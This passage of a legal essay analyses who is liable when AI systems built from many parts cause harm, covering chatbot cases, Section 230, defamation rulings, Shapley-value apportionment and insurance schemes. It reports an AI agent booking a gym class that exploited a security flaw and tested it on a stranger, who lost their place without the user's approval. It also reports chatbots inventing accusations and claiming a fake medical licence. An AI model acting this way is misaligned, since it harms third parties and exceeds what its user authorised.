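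One of Chai's founders told the magazine *Vice* that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai's own work had made the bot more emotional and engaging. This statement went against the company's interests, which makes it more credible than one that shifts blame to someone else. After the death, Chai began showing a message with sources of help when conversations turned to suicide. Neither the developer of a downloaded model nor a persona author could have added that message to the app.

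The case doesn't appear to have reached a court. A claimant would have had to address the possibility that the man's existing distress caused his death. Under the new directive, a company in Chai's position would be the obvious defendant because it sold the finished app, but it could still dispute whether the app caused the death.

### Section 230 and characters that users make

A site that lets users create characters may argue that it only hosts their work. Under Section 230, a website isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law doesn't protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content.

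A site that only stores character cards for people to download has a strong defence, because the cards' text comes from users. Character.AI also uses the cards to generate conversations with its own model. Suppose a user writes a card for "a licensed psychologist", and the model then generates replies to a visitor that include a claim to be licensed, a made-up licence number and advice. The site's model generated both the number and the advice, and the card's author took no part in the conversation. These facts weaken the argument the site could make that its model merely continued what the user had started.

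*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) suggests how a court might divide the content. A federal appeals court denied Section 230 protection for answers to questions that Roommates.com required users to complete, but granted it for comments they wrote freely. The test was whether Roommates.com had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, the site has a stronger argument for protection over the claim to be licensed, which came from the card, than over the invented number. The card's author can't use Section 230 for words they wrote themselves.

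There are other signs that the protection won't extend to generated text. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it might not cover AI-generated content, and the law's two original sponsors have said the same. In *Bouck*, a suit over advertising on a social media platform, the court let claims continue on the theory that the platform's generative tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the court had only assumed the allegations were true, and that its decision doesn't bind other courts.

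States have turned to consumer protection and professional licensing laws. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that presented themselves as sources of mental health care. A user had created one popular Character.AI character, called "Psychologist". In 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker over a character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has barred those who develop or deploy AI from implying that the AI holds a healthcare licence.

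These actions target companies, although users wrote many of the characters. That makes practical sense, because a company can search its whole catalogue for characters that pose as doctors and block such claims in every conversation, whereas suing one hobbyist would remove one character. The companies can reply that they label characters as fictional. That defence is reasonable for an obviously fictional character, such as a wizard, but less convincing for one that insists its medical licence is real.

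### Whose statement a false answer is

Defamation law raises a similar problem, because it depends on identifying who made the statement. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich held on 28 May that Google's AI summaries were Google's own statements. Two publishers had found that the search box suggested the word "scam" after one company's name. The summary that followed began with "yes", accused them of luring customers into subscriptions and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about another business and didn't mention the publishers.

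Google argued that a search engine is responsible for other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation, and that users know to check the links. The court replied that the summary contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and that only Google could influence the algorithms. It added that the publishers couldn't have sued the linked websites, which had never made the accusations, so they might have had no effective protection if Google were answerable only for obvious violations. The same reasoning would help people harmed by an open stack, where a false sentence often has no human author.

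The ruling is only an interim order to stop repeating the claims. German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order, and the court awarded no damages. The publishers had complained to Google beforehand, so the court didn't have to decide whether a duty to check such summaries arises only after a complaint. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

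Other German courts have mostly moved in the same direction. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that rest on different legal grounds, and an appeal in the Hamm case could take the question to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But a Berlin court decided on 1 June that Google was not itself using perfume brands' trademarks when its AI summaries recommended cheap imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes the Munich and Berlin decisions as compatible, because the Berlin summaries stayed close to the search results while the Munich ones added new claims.

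The Munich court didn't need to choose between layers because Google built the model, ran it and displayed the answer. The court emphasized who offers the system and can influence it. In an open stack, that suggests the integrator is responsible, because it selects the parts and presents the answers under its own name. For MJ Rathbun's post, it suggests the operator is responsible, because they controlled both the agent and the blog.

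American courts have gone less far. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's AI tools repeatedly invented crimes and accusations against him (Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The parties treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he must prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. In his favour, he had written to Google's legal department before the statements he is suing over. Google accepted, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't rule on that question.

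The judge also postponed ruling on the effect of Google's accuracy warnings until both sides have produced evidence. Such warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in 2025, where the company showed that the user had seen them.

A warning can protect the company that displays it only if readers see it. MJ Rathbun's readers saw an ordinary blog post, without the warning that a chatbot shows beside its answers.

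### A senator's complaint about Gemma

Google can correct a service it runs after a complaint, but it doesn't control every copy of an open-weight model. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Google to explain why Gemma, its open-weight model, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Blackburn (2025) wrote that Gemma had placed the events in a 1987 election campaign and supplied links to news articles. Her campaign was in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

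Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended the model for factual questions from consumers. Android Authority reports that Google kept the model available to developers. In a second letter, Blackburn objected that the withdrawal didn't affect the hundreds of applications developers had already built with the same weights. She also noted that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, didn't invent accusations when asked the same question, and concluded that the false answer resulted from Google's design choices.

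The comparison is evidence that Google knew how to make a safer product. It is weaker evidence of what Google could have built into the weights, because a hosted service can add searches and filters that a downloaded model lacks. Google could still have tested Gemma with questions about real people before releasing it and told developers how often it invented crimes.

Who made the statement depends on where the model ran. In AI Studio, Google operated the model and displayed the answer, much as it did in Munich. If a company builds the downloaded weights into a public chatbot, that company presents the answer. Someone who runs Gemma at home and reads a false claim about a senator has not defamed her, because defamation requires communication to a third person. Posting the claim online would meet that requirement. Blackburn demanded that Google shut its models down until it can control them,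 which would work for AI Studio but not for downloaded copies. Her letters were political complaints, and no court has ruled on them.

### The Australian gym booking

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an agent to book him a gym class. The agent was OpenClaw running Anthropic's Claude, according to AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026). It found a way to book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed, and told him.

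Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild*, the agent replied that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this on the person at the top of the list, who lost their place. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), says that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

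Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and Andrew may have intended only to ask a question. Negligence doesn't require intent, but he could hardly have foreseen that a request to book a class would lead the agent to exploit a security flaw. By the time he asked about the waiting list, though, he knew the agent had got around one of the gym's limits, and he could move up only at other people's expense. A careful operator would then have told the agent not to touch anyone else's booking.

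The maker of the booking system left out a basic check and bears some responsibility to the gym for that. The flaw doesn't excuse Andrew, because it didn't give anyone permission to cancel a stranger's reservation. Anthropic could make its hosted model less willing to test a suspected flaw on a real person, and OpenClaw's maintainers could require approval before an agent changes other people's records.

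The Australian law firm Mallesons expects organisations to be liable for their agents' acts in many cases. A business using the same agent to obtain appointments for its staff would be easier to sue than a man booking a gym class. Most people wouldn't sue over a harm as small as losing a place on a waiting list, but the same act in a hospital's booking system could delay someone's treatment. Andrew would be easier to find than MJ Rathbun's operator, because the agent had made the bookings for him.

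## Dividing a loss among several contributors

When several contributors are liable for the same harm, someone has to decide how much the victim can collect from each and who bears the cost in the end. For example, the health-coaching company might pay the customer for her full 100,000-euro loss and then recover part of it from the volunteer or the persona author.

### What the victim can collect

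*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main American rules. Suppose a court finds the company 60% at fault for the stroke, the volunteer 30%, and the customer 10% because she stopped her medicine without asking her doctor.

| Rule | What she can collect |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 90,000 euros, all of it from either the company or the volunteer |
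| Separate shares | 60,000 euros from the company and 30,000 from the volunteer |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing, because she was partly at fault |

The first two rows add up to 90,000 euros because they also apply comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation in proportion to her own fault. In many states, a defendant owes the whole sum only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, such as 51%. Under a 51% threshold, the customer could collect 90,000 euros from the company but no more than 30,000 from the volunteer.

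*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how separate shares work. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes it as the first case in which an American jury found a carmaker liable for a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The jury attributed a third of the fault to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver, so Tesla owed a third of the compensatory damages, and it also owed punitive damages. Colorado chose a similar approach for AI in 2026. When automated decisions lead to discrimination claims under state law, courts there decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer.

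Once the victim has been compensated, a contributor who paid can seek recourse from the others. The EU's product liability directive leaves the shares to national law, so countries need some principle for setting them. In an introduction to *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), Bruno Deffains describes the French approach. Those at fault contribute according to how serious their fault was and how much it helped to cause the harm. If nobody was at fault, the shares depend only on each contributor's causal role, and if that is unclear, the contributors pay equally.

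Juries may also blame the AI system itself, which can't be legally at fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in short written cases, and 36% of them attributed some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed it. That count assumes that the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share. Against a more neutral benchmark, in which everyone else's share grows in proportion, blame still shifted towards the user or the victim in 26 of 95 answers.

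Nguyen and colleagues therefore favour joint liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim herself. They leave how liability is divided between a model's developer and its deployer largely to contracts, since both are likely to be corporations. In an open stack, their only contract may be a free licence that disclaims all liability.

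### Intention or the cost of prevention

A court that divides fault needs a reason for the percentages it assigns. Hilbert proposes grading each contributor by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. The maker of a fair die chooses only the odds and doesn't intend a particular result, unlike the maker of a die that can land only one way. On this view, a language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer shaped the odds and answers for the model's general tendencies and known failures. Whoever deploys the model answers for the choice of application, audience, safeguards and warnings, and users answer for their instructions. Hilbert adds that adequate warnings could shift responsibility from the developers of open models to the people who deploy and use them.

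The legal scholar Guido Calabresi instead aimed to reduce the total cost of accidents. He would charge the "cheapest cost avoider", the person who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same idea to AI insurance, where it describes such people as those who can reduce losses most cost-efficiently.

| Contributor | How specific was the intention? | How cheaply could they have prevented the harm? |
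|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Shaped general behaviour | At high cost, since fine-tuning can undo safeguards |
| Volunteer | Changed the model's behaviour, perhaps without meaning to weaken its refusals | With some tests and a warning |
| Persona author | Wrote an instruction never to mention doctors | By leaving out one line, but without knowing of the app |
| Company | Chose a health app, its customers and no filter | By switching on the filter and deleting the line |

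Both approaches suggest that the company should bear some of the loss, but they differ on the persona author. Hilbert's test suggests that the author should bear a substantial share, because no other contributor gave such a specific harmful instruction. Under Calabresi's principle, the author may owe nothing, because the company knew what the app was for and could have deleted that instruction.

They differ even more over malicious skills. Hilbert's test puts most of the responsibility on the stranger who writes the skill, because that person has the most specific intention possible. The registry that lists the skill may be the cheapest cost avoider, since it can remove the skill for every user at once.

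Hilbert's approach fits most people's sense of fairness, but it has no scale for turning intentions into percentages, and Hilbert acknowledges that each party's share is difficult to prove. Calabresi's principle is easier to apply when one contributor could have prevented the whole loss. It helps less when two contributors had to act to prevent it, or when nobody knows what a precaution would have cost. A reasonable compromise is to use Calabresi's principle to decide who must pay the victim and Hilbert's questions to decide how much that contributor can recover from the others.

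### The Shapley value

Neither approach measures how much each contribution added to the danger. Testing one part at a time doesn't measure it either, because parts interact, as they did in the invented replays. In a simulation, Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, planted faults in the messages that payment software received. The faults interacted in 27.8% of the episodes, so their separate effects did not add up to the loss.

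The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among contributors whose effects interact. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses it to divide responsibility between an AI agent's mistakes when a failure needs two of them. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time and record how much each adds on joining. The amount depends on who is already there, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average:

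contributor's value = average over all orders of (total just after joining − total just before)

Suppose an expert asks each of eight versions of the health-coaching app 1,000 varied questions about medicines. F is the volunteer's fine-tune, P is the line in the persona file and I is the company's decision to switch off the filter. All the figures are invented. Harmful answers are rarer here than in the replays, which repeated one risky conversation.

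| Changes present | Harmful answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| F | 4 |
| P | 2 |
| I | 0 |
| F and P | 20 |
| F and I | 10 |
| P and I | 6 |
| F, P and I | 60 |

Three contributions can join in six orders. If F joins first, it adds 4 harmful answers. If P joins next, the total rises from 4 to 20, so P adds 16. Contribution I then adds the remaining 40.

| Order of joining | F adds | P adds | I adds |
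|---|---|---|---|
| F, P, I | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| F, I, P | 4 | 50 | 6 |
| P, F, I | 18 | 2 | 40 |
| P, I, F | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| I, F, P | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| I, P, F | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 24 | 21 | 15 |

The averages add up to 60, so the volunteer's share of the customer's loss is 24/60, or 40%, which is 40,000 euros. The persona author's share is 35%, or 35,000 euros, and the company's is 25%, or 25,000 euros.

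Ferey and Dehez think these properties suit tort law. The shares always add up to the whole loss, so the victim recovers exactly what she lost. Two people who add the same amount to the loss in every combination of contributors pay the same, and nobody's share rises when the amounts they add fall.

The method also handles cases where the usual test of causation fails. That test asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) gives the example of two people who carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, when either fire would have been enough. The house would have burned without either person's act, so neither meets the test, but the Shapley value assigns each of them half the loss. The article suggests using the value as a benchmark for how much a defendant who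 has paid everything can recover from the others.

The numbers look more precise than they are. The 5,000-euro gap between the volunteer and the persona author depends entirely on four small counts, 4 against 2 and 10 against 6, and chance could easily reverse it in another round of tests. Each extra contribution also doubles the number of versions to test, so ten contributions would require 1,024 versions.

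Using an AI to score the answers adds more uncertainty. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an AI judge scored the same answers three times on settings meant to make it consistent. For 22% of the scoring criteria, its scores still differed for at least one combination of contributors.

### How the baseline changes the shares

The calculation above assumes the app would exist with or without its filter, so the company's only contribution is switching the filter off. But the company also launched the app. Suppose no harm could have happened unless the company launched the app with the filter off. Every version without I then scores 0, including F and P together, which scored 20 before. The company's share rises from 25% to about 38%, making it the largest, even though the customer used the same app.

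| Starting assumption | Developer | Volunteer | Persona author | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app exists with or without its filter | 0% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Nothing happens unless the company launches with the filter off | 0% | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| The app exists either way, but the model counts as a contribution too | 31% | 27% | 24% | 18% |
| All three changes were necessary in the customer's own conversation | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

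The model developer has no share in most rows because its model is part of the baseline. All eight versions contain either the original model or a fine-tune of it, so the tests never measure what the original contributes. The framework has no share there for the same reason. If the expert adds the model as a fourth contribution, the developer has the largest share, because without the model there are no answers. Neither result shows whether the developer made the model carelessly.

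Sharma's experiment shows how much money can depend on this choice. In the episodes with planted message faults, the analysis attributed the entire \$114,383 loss to the payment software's decisions when those were the only causes it could consider. A missing message could not be identified as the cause. A company that commissions an expert report could influence the result in the same way by choosing which parts the expert may change.

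The most defensible baseline is what each contributor would have done with reasonable care. The expert would compare the fine-tune with one whose maker had preserved the refusals, and the original model with one that its developer had tested properly. A developer would then be assigned no share of the loss if it had taken reasonable care. But the court would have to decide what reasonable care required before anyone could run the tests, so the calculation can't replace that decision.

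### Causal share and fault

Even with a good baseline, a causal share doesn't measure fault. The volunteer's share would still be 40% even if they had published a clear warning that the model was unsafe for health advice. The company's 25% doesn't account for the company having chosen the fine-tune and the persona file, both of which it could have replaced.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a court first divides the loss by causation where it can, and then divides each remaining part by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that this method matches a weighted version of the Shapley value, in which a contributor who was more at fault bears a larger share of any harm that took several people to cause.

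Their main example is an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable after childhood polio, fell on the badly maintained forecourt of her employer, Barclays. Her hospital then negligently advised an amputation. The bank settled with her for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The court attributed £53,945 to the fall alone and made the bank bear all of it. It split the remaining £112,008, the cost of the amputation, 25% to the bank and 75% to the trust. In total, the bank bore about £82,000 and the trust about £84,000.

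The stroke doesn't divide into stages like that, but a court could apply weights to the test figures. Of the 60 harmful answers, 6 come from one change alone and 54 appear only when changes combine. If the court assigned 70% of the fault to the company and 15% to each of the other two, the company's share would rise from 25% to about 49%. If the court decided that all three changes had been necessary to the answer the customer received, it would use only the weights, and the company would pay 70%.

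Economists disagree about whether Shapley shares encourage people to take enough care. Ferey and Dehez point out that the best incentives may require those who caused a harm to pay more in total than the victim lost. In *Webb*, that might mean the bank paying the full £165,953 and the trust another £112,008. By contrast, *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that Shapley shares give the right incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation, a condition that fails if one contributor never pays.

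Courts are unlikely to calculate Shapley shares soon, but doing so can help identify weak rules of thumb. In *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2022) compared Shapley shares with lawyers' proposals to divide cartel damages by sales, by profits or equally, and found that the proposals mostly conflicted with the firms' relative responsibility. Dividing an AI loss by each component's download count would probably reflect responsibility no better.

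### When a contributor is missing or insolvent

Suppose the court adopts the original shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, all three contributors are liable, and nobody can find the persona author.

| Rule and circumstances | Customer receives | Company pays | Volunteer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | €65,000 | €25,000 | €40,000 |
| Separate shares, and the volunteer has no money | €25,000 | €25,000 | €0 |
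| Joint liability, with the missing share divided in proportion | €100,000 | €38,462 | €61,538 |
| Joint liability, and the volunteer has no money | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |

The customer loses the persona author's 35,000 euros if shares are separate, but a solvent defendant pays that sum if liability is joint. Nguyen and colleagues report that American rules usually divide a missing share among the remaining defendants in proportion to their own shares. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, for example, two solvent defendants with shares of 10% and 40% ended up with 20% and 80%.

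Joint liability can be very harsh on someone who did little wrong. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, one defendant is 1% at fault but has much more money than the other, and the victim may choose to collect 99% of the loss from that defendant alone. An open stack could produce a similar result if the company were bankrupt and the volunteer owned a house. Separate shares, on the other hand, make the customer bear the risk that a contributor is anonymous, even though the company chose to use that contributor's work.

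The best solution is probably to apply joint liability only to businesses and to limit volunteers to their own share, if they are liable at all. The company could then protect itself by using parts from people it can identify, or by pricing in the risk of using other parts. Joint liability would still not help the customer if the company had no money.

Registration could make some contributors easier to find. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties every AI agent to an identifiable legal person. Such a rule might have revealed who ran MJ Rathbun, but it wouldn't have identified whoever wrote a persona file, because the file isn't an agent. People who intend harm would also have good reason not to register. The paper lists participants outside its framework as a limitation.

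### Clean-up liability, pooled funds and compulsory insurance

Other industries have faced losses with many contributors, some of them missing. Hilbert suggests three American models, for toxic waste, vaccines and nuclear power.

Superfund, the 1980 programme for cleaning up polluted sites, is the closest to joint liability. A single polluter may have to pay for a whole site unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. This is stricter than Hilbert's description, in which each polluter is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Two railway companies proved such a basis in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009). The trial court had based their share on the size of their land, how long a chemical business had used it and which chemicals were involved. It added a margin for error, and the Supreme Court accepted the resulting 9%.

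A similar rule for AI would make businesses prove their own shares of the loss, which is sensible because they have the logs and can pay for the tests. But most of the harmful answers in the invented tests need several changes at once, unlike pollution from neighbouring plots, which roughly adds up. Many businesses would therefore fail to prove a separate share and would have to pay for the whole loss. The rule would be hard to justify for volunteers, since few could afford to gather the evidence.

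The vaccine programme pays victims from a tax on each dose and presumes that the vaccine caused certain injuries. According to Hilbert, about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. These settlements are good evidence that a fund can compensate people without resolving every dispute about causation. Haykel sees speed as the main attraction of no-fault schemes.

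Such a scheme is harder to design for assistants. The vaccine programme covers a limited set of products and recognised injuries, while an assistant can cause anything from a stroke to a deleted photo album. Nobody can tax each copy of a free model, so the money would have to come from paid apps or hosted services. A flat tax would also charge careful and careless companies the same amount. A fund that covered only serious physical injury and could reclaim its payments from careless businesses would avoid the worst of these problems.

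American nuclear operators buy their own insurance and must all contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than one operator's cover. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not exhaust the operator's own insurance, so the pool remains largely untested. The arrangement depends on having a small number of licensed operators, so it might suit the few companies that train the most powerful models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions a related proposal to make developers alone strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophes. That proposal would not help with one customer's stroke, and nobody could collect pool contributions from everyone who uploads a fine-tune.

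Compulsory insurance fits the health-coaching company better, but insurers would have to offer suitable policies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that general liability cover might apply when an agent built into a physical product injures someone, and technology errors cover when a developer has built an agent negligently. An app that causes a stroke doesn't clearly fit either description. Insurers would also want to know which model, persona and filters a company uses, which could encourage companies to keep better records. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability without a practical way to insure against it could discourage people from using agents at all.

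Car insurance offers the most useful precedent for a missing contributor. Drivers must have insurance, but the Insurance Research Council estimated that about one American driver in seven had none in 2022. EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Insurers typically finance it, so insured drivers ultimately pay. A similar body for AI could charge a levy on the insurance of companies that sell assistants, and pay the customer if the company that sold her the assistant were both uninsured and bankrupt. Covering injuries from assistants that people assemble at home would be more controversial, because the companies paying the levy would bear the cost of harm from agents they had no part in building, though insured drivers already bear a similar cost for hit-and-run drivers.
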